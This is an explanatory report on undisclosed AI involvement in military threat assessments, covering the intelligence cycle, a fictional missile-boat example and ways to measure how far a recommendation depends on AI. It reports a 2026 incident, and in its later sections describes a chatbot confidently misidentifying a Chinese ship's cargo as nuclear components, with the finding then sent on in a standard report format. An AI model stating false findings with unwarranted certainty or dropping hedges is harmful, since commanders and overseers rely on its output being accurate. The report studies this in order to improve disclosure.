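# Hidden AI involvement in military threat assessments and recommendations, and how to reveal it to decision-makers

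## How a threat assessment reaches a commander, and where AI enters

A military threat assessment or recommendation has hidden artificial intelligence (AI) involvement when a commander or official relies on it without knowing that an AI system helped produce it, what the system did, or how much the result depends on the system. An AI system is involved if its output shaped what people passed on at any step between the raw data and the recommendation. The decision-maker is the person who approves, changes or rejects the recommendation and is accountable for the consequences.

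The problem arises from how armed forces divide their work. When a commander must decide whether an approaching vessel is dangerous, other people, often in other organisations, study the drone footage, listen to the intercepted radio traffic and send up their conclusions. Long before AI existed, commanders depended on work they could not inspect. Software now does part of that work at nearly every stage, sometimes before any person has looked at the data.

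### From raw data to a recommendation

Armed forces describe the path a threat assessment takes to a commander as a cycle. They divide it differently, though the underlying work is much the same. British doctrine, set out in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, has four steps: direction, collection, processing and dissemination. American joint doctrine has six, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), mainly because it separates processing from analysis and adds a stage for evaluation.

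A threat assessment starts with the commander, who has to say what he or she needs to know. According to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Insights and Best Practices Focus Paper*, setting those priorities is a job for the commander and the heads of operations and intelligence together. Collectors then gather material from satellites, drones, intercepted signals, human sources and public media. The US Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* calls this material "raw intelligence" because nobody has examined it thoroughly yet.

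Specialists next turn the raw material into a form analysts can use. They process images and identify what is in them, such as a ship that appears as a pale smudge on the water. They also decode messages and translate broadcasts into English. Analysts then compare and weigh this information, add context and write an assessment of what is happening and what it probably means. The result is an intelligence product, which may be a report, an image, a briefing or a database entry that one unit issues for others to use.

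Much of this happens outside the commander's headquarters. Nine of the 18 US intelligence organisations are part of the Defense Department, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and maps. Each regional command also has an intelligence directorate, but the Joint Chiefs' paper advises commands to draw on outside organisations for deeper analysis. The officer who signs a report may therefore never have met the person who examined the imagery used in it.

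Before a threat assessment becomes a recommendation, a planning staff has to turn it into options, which soldiers call courses of action. According to a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, US Army staff gather information, work out how it affects each course of action and use it in their recommendations. The handbook also warns that early errors by a staff unfamiliar with the process become more troublesome as planning continues, which applies well beyond the Army.

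A proposal to attack a particular person, object or place, called a target nomination, goes through a further review. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* lists the stages as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting guide, the commander's decision is phase four, after setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, and analysing the means available to strike them.

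The commander normally receives a finished report and a briefing, with a recommended option and perhaps one or two alternatives. They can ask questions and send the staff back for more, but the questions have to start from what is on the page or the slide.

### The kinds of AI along the path

Computers have supported military decisions since the 1970s, at first through complex decision trees that experts built by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Newer systems instead learn patterns from large amounts of data. An AI decision-support system is software that uses such methods to analyse data and give decision-makers assessments or recommendations. The term covers very different tools, which are used at different points on an assessment's path to the commander.

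| Step | Who normally does it | Kinds of AI that can help | What goes forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensor operators, agencies, commercial suppliers | Image recognition that helps choose which images to view | Images, recordings, messages |
| Detection | Imagery analysts | Image recognition | Marked and labelled objects |
| Translation | Linguists | Speech recognition and machine translation | Text in the analyst's language |
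| Combination of sources | Analysts | Data-fusion software | One picture built from many feeds |
| Assessment | Analysts and intelligence officers | Language models that summarise and draft | A signed report |
| Options | Planning staff | Planning and ranking tools | Ranked courses of action |
| Briefing | A staff officer | Language models that draft briefings | A recommendation |
| Approval | The commander | None, where a person must approve | An order |

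AI first enters the process through image recognition. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described an analyst's routine at a June 2026 conference covered in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. The analyst first runs computer vision on an image, and the software already helps choose which images to examine. The analyst can dispute a label the software puts on an image, but if the software ranks an image low and nobody opens it, the report contains nothing to dispute.

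AI may even have been used before the data reach the agency. NGA buys unclassified analysis from private companies under a programme called Luno, which covers economic monitoring and activity in areas of interest. Sandra Auchter, the agency's commercial chief, said 85 to 90 percent of Luno contracts use some form of AI (Defense Daily, *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says*, May 2026). She said the figure had shocked her, so a commander three organisations downstream has little chance of guessing it.

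Translation tools often do more than translate. Wood and colleagues describe a system marketed by the company Primer that filters music and other interference out of intercepted audio, isolates Russian speech, translates it into English and summarises the translation. An analyst who reads only the summary relies on all of these steps. Data-fusion software draws on a wider range of sources. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar and acoustic data, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. It runs separate models on each kind of data, alerts operators when conditions they have set are met, and answers questions in plain English.

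Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text by predicting likely continuations. Some of their military uses are mundane. Former Pentagon officials told CBS News (*How the military is using AI in war*) that the department uses AI much as consumers do, to summarize large amounts of information. Vendors also advertise language models for drafting the reports and briefings that inform commanders.

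Planning tools are at the far end, and the US Air Force has tested them since 2025 in a series of experiments known as DASH. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) describes one experiment in which software from two vendors generated more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. That is about 300 options per problem, more than any staff will read, so the ranking largely determines which ones a person considers.

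Speed and quality are good reasons to want such tools. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that people in the third DASH experiment typically needed about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent. The combat was simulated and organisers fed in the weather by hand, so the 97 percent was achieved in simpler conditions than real combat. One participating officer called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Still, a commander who refused all such help on principle would probably get slower and worse plans. The Air Force intends these tools for operational use, and by September 2026 it had built the framework so that successful ones could move onto classified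 networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

Wood and colleagues conclude from this variety that people should stop talking about "AI" in general and name the system they mean. A translation model may mistranslate a local dialect and flag a harmless idiom as suspicious. A face-recognition model may match the wrong person. A commander who is told only that "AI was used" does not know which of these errors to check for, and each requires a quite different check.

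### Tools that describe and tools that recommend

The most important distinction among these tools is their function, and Blanchard and Bruun (2025) separate three in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. A tool can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend a course of action or a target. One product may do any or all of these. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) similarly sort military uses into awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and they find that the products on sale routinely fall into more than one category.

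A description, such as "This vessel is a missile boat", is true or false, and someone could in principle check it. A recommendation, such as "Attack the vessel now", contains that description and adds a judgement about which risks are worth running. Predictions can't be checked when they are made, because the events haven't happened yet. Probasco and colleagues would trust a forecast of where a ballistic missile will land, which rests on physics, much more than a forecast of what an enemy will choose to do.

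Wood and colleagues consider recommending targets the graver use of AI, since it lets people hand over the question of who might live or die. That seems right morally, but they concede in a footnote that an intelligence tool and a targeting tool can make the same mistake, with the same degree of inaccuracy. The descriptive tool may even be harder for a commander to guard against, because its output looks like a fact rather than a proposal to accept or refuse.

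Assessments are also hard to separate from recommendations in practice. Israeli intelligence analysts have described to reporters a system called Lavender, which gives each person in a database a risk score based on signs such as phone contacts and frequent changes of address. Each score is an estimate that describes a person, but the scores become target nominations once the list is sorted by score and the top entries are put forward for possible attack.

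### The human in the loop

Armed forces usually answer worries about these systems by pointing to the human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before anyone carries it out. This answer has merit. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack a target without further human input, so a false identification can lead straight to an attack. With decision support, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, a false identification does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. In some systems, a setting determines whether a person makes the decision. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself.

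But "human in the loop" can mean many things. In March 2026 the retired US admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that American forces were processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. "A human is still in the loop," he said. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds around the clock, but many people share that load, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, and neither does the phrase "in the loop."

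*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, works through a case in which analysts ask a system to find and rank targets. The system combines intercepted conversations, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. A targeting analyst picks one target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only forces already nearby, and the system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of letting the target escape against the greater risk to civilians. They make a real judgement, but the system has already shaped the list of targets and the strike options.

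In that case everyone can at least see the system at work, including its confidence levels and its warning about the blast. People may still not check such output carefully enough, a separate problem that psychologists call automation bias. A commander further from the screen may not know there is machine output to check.

### An example: the missile boat

A fictional case makes this concrete. A naval commander is taking a group of ships through a narrow strait.

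1. A detection model scans drone footage and flags a vessel as a missile boat.
2. An analyst looks at the flagged footage and confirms the identification.
3. A translation model renders an intercepted radio message into English.
4. A language model summarises the identification and the translated message in two paragraphs.
5. An intelligence officer edits the summary and signs it as a report.
6. A planning tool ranks three responses: attack the vessel, warn it off, or shadow it.
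7. A staff officer briefs the commander on the first of them.
8. The commander approves the attack.

Four AI steps (1, 3, 4 and 6) and three human staff steps (2, 5 and 7) precede the decision. The commander receives only the products of steps 5 and 7, a report signed by an officer and a briefing from a staff member, and both look just as they would have twenty years ago.

Nobody in this chain has lied or broken a procedure. The analyst checked the footage, but only after the model had selected it and identified what it showed. The intelligence officer read and improved the summary, but no linguist heard the original message, and the officer's signature does not show whether one did. The staff officer did not pass the two lower-ranked responses on to the commander. The commander is formally a human in the loop, with the authority to refuse.

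The vessel may well be a missile boat, the translation may be perfect, and attacking may be the best of the three responses. But the commander cannot tell from the report and the briefing whether all four models performed well or the second one misinterpreted a fisherman's joke. What would the commander need to know about those four steps to decide well?

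## What it means for AI involvement to be hidden

The commander in the strait doesn't know that AI helped at all, while another commander might know that it helped but not what it did. AI involvement is "hidden" in both cases, so a useful description of a case has to specify what is unknown, to whom, and why.

The paper *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024) lists 149 questions about the disclosure duties in the European Union's AI Act. For military advice, these three help a great deal because different answers call for different remedies. For example, a commander can learn what a model did from a label only if the person who writes the label knows.

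### What is unknown

Knowing only that AI helped is least useful to a commander because, as Wood and colleagues argue, it doesn't show which errors to look for. Commanders can work that out if they know what the system did. If they also know how much depends on its output, they can judge whether such an error would change the decision.

Of the office workers surveyed for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 118 (11.9 percent) took disclosure to mean saying both that AI helped and how much it contributed, which let recipients decide how closely to check the work. Another 50 (5 percent) rejected special disclosure or reversed the duty to disclose, some because AI had become too ordinary to mention. That reasoning applies to intelligence products too if nearly all of them involve AI. Disclosing its presence would then give the reader almost no information, and only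 what it did and how much it contributed would still be worth reporting.

Heavy AI involvement can also be open. In April 2026 the CIA used AI to create an intelligence report with no human involvement in the writing, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Readers who know this know the full extent of AI's role in writing the report. The missile-boat recommendation involves less AI, but more of that involvement is hidden.

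### Who does not know, and why

In the missile-boat case, different people know about different parts of the four AI steps. The analyst knows about the detection model from its flag on the footage. The intelligence officer probably knows that a language model drafted the summary, but may think a linguist translated the radio message into English. The staff officer knows that software ranked the options. Quite possibly none of the three knows that a machine translated the message, in which case nobody could list all four steps for the commander.

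Whether AI involvement counts as hidden depends on what the decision-maker knows, because that person answers for the result. What other people involved in the assessment know still matters, since an officer can't pass on what nobody told them. An overseer, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, may have more trouble finding out about the AI involvement than the commander, who can at least call the analyst while the events are fresh.

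AI involvement may be hidden for four kinds of reasons, and several may apply in one case. People may conceal AI use on purpose, not mention it because nobody asked, or not know about it themselves. The software may also present its results without showing where AI was used.

From the outside, failing to mention AI use can look the same as concealing it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, distinguished the two in an experiment with 300 users of language models. They counted people as passive if they would not volunteer their AI use but would answer honestly when asked, and as active concealers if they would hide it even then. For a general information search, 40 percent intended to stay silent and 16 percent to conceal. For five more personal or demanding tasks, including work tasks, the figures were 72 and 54 percent. These intentions depended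 mainly on how people expected others to judge them. The participants were civilians stating intentions in 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to a military staff today. The distinction between the two behaviours carries over better. A commander who asked directly would get an honest answer from an officer who had merely stayed silent, but not from one who meant to hide the AI use.

Writers and readers also disagree about whether AI use needs to be disclosed. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 American adults a short scenario in which they were either the reader or the writer of a text. Those in the writer's position had about 80 percent lower odds of thinking disclosure necessary. When the writer had let AI take the lead, readers saw more need for disclosure, while writers saw less. Nobody has shown that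 military staff behave similarly, but if they do, commanders will hear least about AI involvement when they would most want to know about it.

Fang and colleagues suggest this is partly because people stop noticing AI that is built into their writing software. Participants in the research for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which describes a tool for writing disclosure statements, found it hard to reconstruct their AI use afterwards when they had spread it over time and several tools. An officer who meant to mention AI use in the evening may by then be unable to say where they used it.

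The design of a system or report can hide AI involvement even from diligent, honest staff. In the main report of the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel describes how one complex system can combine several analyses into a single output. The user then sees one result where there used to be several, each produced by a person. An ordinary report format can have the same effect. In a 2026 incident, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a US analyst had AI package a chatbot's findings as a standard intelligence report. A rule against lying about AI would not fix a screen that doesn't show AI involvement or a form that has no place to record it.

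### Opacity, secrecy and lack of control

Hidden AI involvement is a different problem from "black boxes", the subject of much of the worry about military AI. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal process they cannot. An analyst may know exactly which model flagged a vessel but not why, so the model is opaque, but its involvement is known. The involvement of a simple, fully understood model can also be hidden if nobody mentions it.

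Opacity may be easier to live with than hidden involvement. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust does not require transparency. If soldiers test an opaque system under a great many conditions and it works as intended every time, they have good grounds to call it capable and reliable, much as they trust colleagues whose minds they can't see into. Wood compares the user to a dog handler, who learns through familiarity when the animal is likely to misbehave. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly holds that an experienced person can judge the system itself, even without understanding its workings. These are good arguments about opacity, but they don't help the commander in the strait, because they apply only when the user knows an AI system is involved.

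State secrecy is a separate problem from hiding AI involvement from commanders, because it keeps information from people outside the armed forces. *The Double Black Box*, by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in Just Security, describes how classification already makes national security decisions hard for legislators and courts to check, and how opaque AI adds to the difficulty. Commanders normally have access to the classified information. A government could publish a full list of its military AI systems while its commanders did not know which of them had shaped a particular briefing, or it could keep the list secret and brief its commanders thoroughly. The two problems overlap when a unit classifies its own tools so tightly that the commander who relies on their output isn't cleared to know about them.

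*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes external transparency, which concerns what governments tell outsiders, from internal transparency, which concerns what a military's own operators can know about how its systems function. Hidden AI involvement is an internal failure, but it can occur even when internal transparency in this sense is good. The analyst, the officer and the planner could each understand their own tool perfectly, and the commander would still receive a report and a briefing that mentioned none of those tools.

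Hidden AI involvement is also different from a lack of human control. Holland Michel warns that merging many steps into one output could leave a person with nothing to do but approve or reject a plan. That can happen even when the AI's role is disclosed, as when an operator has ten seconds to accept a recommendation labelled as machine-made. The commander in the strait might have an hour, a lawyer at hand and full authority to refuse, and still not know that software translated the radio message. More time alone would not reveal it. But the two problems make each other worse. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output and check it against another source, and users can't challenge an output as a machine's unless they know a machine produced it.

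### Three measures of degree

There are at least three ways to measure how much an assessment depends on AI, and they can give very different numbers for the missile boat. The case is invented, so the figures are only illustrations.

The simplest measure is the share of steps that AI performed. Before the commander's decision there were seven steps, and AI did four of them, or 57 percent. A legal threshold such as "based solely on AI" would not be met, because people did the other three. But the share depends on how one divides the process into steps. If the translation software first filters out noise, then isolates the speech, then translates it, one could count three steps instead of one. The share would then rise to six of nine, even though nothing in the strait had changed. The measure also gives tidying a paragraph the same weight as identifying a warship.

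Some software projects use categories instead of a percentage. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in open-source projects, describes how picoclaw asks contributors to choose among "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". Even "fully AI-generated" code is expected to have been reviewed and validated by a person, and "mostly human-written" covers both code with a few AI suggestions and code with none. Categories avoid false precision, and some of the DAISY participants doubted that numbers could capture such work. But a commander wants to know what would happen if some of the work were wrong, which categories based on who wrote it don't show.

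One can also measure the share of evidence that passed through AI. The recommendation rests on two sources, the drone footage and the radio message, and both went through a model, so the share is two of two. Unlike the step count, this shows that no evidence reached the commander by an entirely human route. It is still rather crude, because it doesn't distinguish the footage, which the analyst looked at, from the message, which nobody listened to. If one counts only evidence whose original no person examined, the share is one of two.

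The remaining measure is counterfactual: whether the recommendation would change if someone removed an AI output or had a person redo the work. Without the detection model, perhaps nobody would have looked at that stretch of footage, and there would be no recommendation. But if an analyst had watched the same footage unaided and found the same missile boat, the recommendation would stand. Removing the output tests whether the AI mattered to the outcome, while redoing the work tests whether it mattered that a machine did it rather than a person. The second test is closer to what a commander worried about machine error needs.

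Suppose the staff would recommend an attack only if the radio message sounded threatening, and a person would agree with every AI output except, in some versions, the translation. The three measures then give the following results.

| Version of the case | Steps done by AI | Sources that passed through AI | Would the recommendation change if people redid the AI's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI steps, accurate translation | 4 of 7 | 2 of 2 | No |
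| Four AI steps, mistranslated joke | 4 of 7 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| AI only translates, mistranslated joke | 1 of 7 | 1 of 2 | Yes |

The step count and the evidence count don't distinguish the harmless version from the disastrous one with the same four AI steps. They are also lowest for a version in which the attack depends entirely on a machine's mistake. The counterfactual measure therefore matters most, because it is the only one about the commander's choice between attacking, warning and shadowing.

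Testing one AI output at a time can miss the AI's effect on a recommendation. Suppose the AI mistranslates a message and also gets a sighting wrong, and the staff would recommend an attack based on either one alone. Correcting only one error leaves the other to support the attack, so a reviewer who tests each output separately will conclude that neither mattered, even though the whole recommendation rests on the two together.

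*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) addresses this kind of case with the example of an election won 11–0, in which no single vote changed the result. It defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that cause decisive. In the election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter for the winner scores 1/6. For the missile boat, one other correction is enough, so each AI output scores 1/2, whereas the one-at-a-time test gives zero. If the recommendation needed both sources, each would score 1. The scores are therefore not probabilities or shares of a whole. Calculating them also requires knowing exactly how the inputs combine, which a real staff may not know.

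The counterfactual is also the hardest measure to obtain. A commander who usually accepts the system's advice does not necessarily depend on it, because the commander might have made the same decisions without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring formula recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of the cases where the judge saw it and in about 70 percent of the cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and it did not significantly improve the decisions.

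That result is an average over nearly 1,900 hearings, whereas the commander is dealing with one vessel. To learn how a person would have understood the radio message, someone has to find a linguist, play the recording without revealing the machine's version, and wait for an answer. Doing this for every AI output would use up the time the AI saved.

The commander can, however, answer part of the question without a linguist by asking the staff whether they would still recommend an attack if the message were harmless. If they would, the quality of the translation hardly matters. If they wouldn't, the commander knows to have the one available linguist check that message. The commander is much more likely to ask if somebody has mentioned that software did the translating.

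### Hard cases

A spelling checker that only looks words up in a dictionary isn't AI in the relevant sense, but one built on a language model is. If it corrects "misile" in the signed report without the commander's knowledge, the definition counts that as hidden AI involvement, but the degree is zero and it is no cause for concern. Exempting such tools by name would be worse than counting harmless corrections, because many of them also offer to tighten the prose. An officer who accepts a change from "may be a missile boat" to "is a missile boat" has let the checker alter the assessment.

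Machine translation is clearly AI involvement, but people easily overlook it because its output looks like a quotation. A report that puts a machine translation of a fisherman's words in quotation marks attributes to him English that he never spoke. If the commander would assume a linguist translated his words, the AI involvement is hidden, however good the software is.

The AI ranking that decides which images an analyst opens is harder to classify. It may leave no words or labels in the report, and the stricter evidence count is zero because the analyst examines every image the report relies on. The ranking still counts as AI involvement because it affects which images people see, and therefore what they pass on. People would probably not count it intuitively. In a survey by Fang and colleagues, respondents had about two and a half times the odds of wanting disclosure when AI text went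 straight into the final product as when it served only as a reference, and a ranking adds no text to the product. Testing the ranking's effect is also laborious, since a person would have to look through the images that nobody opened.

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), a survey about scientific work, defines high human involvement as a person contributing most of the work and closely verifying the AI's output, and low involvement as the reverse on both counts. An AI draft that a person has fully rechecked falls between the two. If the officer compared every sentence with the original sources, the recommendation probably depends little on a machine having written it. It may still depend on what the draft left out, because checking each sentence doesn't reveal omissions. "Rechecked" can also mean anything from reviewing the footage again to reading the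 page for typos. One respondent in the workplace survey asked colleagues to "be clear what & how much you validated", which is a better request than asking whether a person was involved.

Last, a commander may know that the headquarters platform "uses AI" but not where, so the AI's function and degree of involvement remain hidden. Marijan asks whether a commander needs to understand how each node of an AI system is connected. The commander probably doesn't, because months of experience with a platform can justify some trust in it as a whole, as Wood's dog handler shows. But that trust concerns the platform's usual performance, and the commander still doesn't know whether today's recommendation rests on a tested ship-recognition model or on a translation from a dialect the software rarely processes.

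Such a commander may also carry more of the blame. Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame with the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor didn't know about. They note that in legal arguments, what the doctor should have known may matter more than what the doctor did know. By that standard, the commander who knew that the platform used AI is harder to excuse than the one in the strait, because that commander had a reason to ask where it was used.

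## AI-written reports presented as ordinary staff work

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated through the US military. According to the report, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but the report was false. An analyst had taken its main finding from a chatbot and sent the report out in the usual format.

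The incident became public on 18 September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Unlike the missile boat, this case is real, and the AI involvement was simpler, with one analyst using AI twice instead of four models working in a chain.

### What happened with the Chinese ship

The analyst worked for a special operations command and was looking at intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of what followed.

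1. The analyst asked a chatbot about the intelligence on the manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts held by the government and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which then went to military officials.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
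5. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off.

CNN had four anonymous sources, but they didn't all confirm every detail. Ynet attributes the whole story to all four, while ProTV's Romanian-language *O eroare a inteligenței artificiale „aproape a declanșat un război”* specifies which sources gave which details.

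| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | All four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Similar AI errors had happened before in US intelligence | One source |
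| Which chatbot it was, and whether it was a commercial or a government product | CNN could not find out |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| The ship's name and the exact date | Not public |
| Whether the report carried any marking about AI | Not public |
| Who, if anyone, reviewed the report before it went out | Not public |

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, had not replied to the news agency AFP when The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) went online that day. No official finding or denial seems to have appeared since, although Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senators have asked for investigations. The public evidence therefore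 consists of accounts from four unnamed people whom CNN judged to be well informed. Their accounts are decent evidence that the incident took place, but weaker evidence for details that only one or two of them described.

The claim about nearly starting a war is one person's opinion. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that too little public evidence exists to tell whether boarding the ship would have led to a clash with China. The plan was to board the ship, though some headlines described it as an attack. Even if nobody had fired a shot, sending armed personnel onto a Chinese ship during a war because of cargo it wasn't carrying would have been a serious mistake.

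### Why the report looked sound

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. This was fairly reasonable. Ynet calls the standard report the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, and for a long time they had good reason to. Only trained people could write such reports, and writing them took time, so the format was indirect evidence that a trained person had spent time on the material.

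A chatbot can put any text into the same format in seconds, so the format is now much weaker evidence that anyone checked the report. Suppose a unit issues 100 reports a week and its analysts check all of them. If chatbots let it issue another 25 that nobody checks, the share of checked reports falls from 100 to 80 percent, and readers can't see the change because all 125 look the same. These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect such a shift. Some veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has put analysts under more pressure to produce and send out intelligence quickly. Several sources also said that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, are more likely to trust them without enough scrutiny.

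The wording of a report can mislead its readers too. Manifests and intercepts are often incomplete or ambiguous, and a careful analyst who can't identify a material from them will say so, or at least write "possibly". A chatbot given the same evidence may answer confidently. Perfil cites a 2024 warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that generative AI can present false statements with apparent certainty. If the analyst has AI rewrite the finding as a report, the AI may also drop a "possibly" at that stage. The text of the report on the Chinese ship is secret, so it isn't known whether that happened there.

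Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay with a good example of what tidy wording can hide. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had seen much the same intelligence but gave him different answers. The essay imagines an AI system that merges their views into a single probability of 63.7 percent. That number looks more precise than the advisers' answers, but it hides their disagreement. Obama could ask the most doubtful adviser what the others had missed, but he couldn't have done so if he had seen only the merged figure.

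When a report carries the name of an analyst at a known command, readers will assume that the analyst drew the conclusion. They then judge the chatbot's conclusion by a record that the command earned mostly through its own people's work. The name also leads them to think that someone can explain the finding. A commander who had telephoned this analyst to ask why the cargo was nuclear might have heard only the chatbot's answer, unless the analyst had gone back to the manifest.

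### Three kinds of unstated use

An analyst can leave their use of a chatbot out of a report in quite different circumstances, and the report may look the same in all of them.

An analyst may have used a tool that the command doesn't allow, for example by pasting intelligence into a public chatbot. Mentioning the chatbot in the report would mean admitting the violation, so a disclosure rule will probably reveal few such cases. Blocking public chatbots on work computers and offering staff a decent approved one would likely help more.

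In other cases, the AI tool is allowed and the analyst doesn't mention using it, perhaps because the report form has no place for it or because chatbots have become as ordinary as search engines. This analyst has no reason to hide it, so a question on the form might be enough to get it disclosed.

In the mildest case, the analyst reads the manifest, checks the intercepts and reaches a conclusion before having AI put it into the standard format. If the analyst rereads the result carefully, the commander loses very little by not knowing about the AI. The second use of AI in the ship incident was of this kind, and would have been harmless if the finding had been sound. A label that mentioned only the formatting would have been true but badly misleading, because it would have left out the first use.

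The ship report as a whole clearly wasn't a mild case, because the chatbot supplied the finding. It is not known whether the tool was allowed. The classified intercepts make a government system somewhat more likely, since a public chatbot would not normally have access to them, but the analyst could have entered them into a public one.

An approved internal tool may not be much more accurate than a commercial chatbot. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick." Permission to use a chatbot with secret material shows that the government trusts its security, but is no evidence that it can recognise nuclear components in a cargo list. Learning that the analyst had used an approved tool would therefore have given a commander little reason to be more confident in the finding.

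### How many staff use chatbots

Chatbots quickly became widely available in the US military. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, and a memo that month called for an "AI-first" force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The strategy aims to give the department's three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading American AI models at all classification levels, Hindustan Times reports. Access at all classification levels matters most for intelligence work, because it brings general-purpose chatbots onto the networks where analysts handle secrets.

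Some intelligence staff had started using generative AI earlier. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes a Pacific deployment of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, about 2,500 service members on three ships. The Marines who sorted foreign intelligence and alerted their superiors to possible local threats first used generative AI for this work during the deployment.

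The best public figure on use comes from the department. It said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. That is over 40 percent of the three million. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, users entered roughly 15 to 70 prompts each on average, or between one every ten days and one every two days. The average user was therefore trying out the platform or using it occasionally, though some people presumably used it all day. The figure covers budgets and emails as well as intelligence, and it doesn't show how many prompts contributed to a report.

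The analyst may have used a tool other than GenAI.mil. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists several deals the Pentagon made with AI suppliers in 2026, including one in February for the chatbot Grok and one in May with NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon. These deals make it harder to guess which chatbot the analyst asked.

There seems to be no published figure for how often military staff use chatbots without saying so. Zhang and colleagues' figures come from civilians, and CNN's single source said only that the ship hallucination was not an isolated case. But with so many users, even rare behaviour would matter. If one in a thousand of the 1.3 million users had once put an unchecked chatbot finding into a report, that would be 1,300 people. This illustrates the scale but is not an estimate, since most of these users don't write intelligence reports.

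US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under different instructions, with no single standard for verifying AI output before people act on it. The Pentagon office meant to support responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review described in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. The office's working council, where different parts of the department could share information, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its organisers were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

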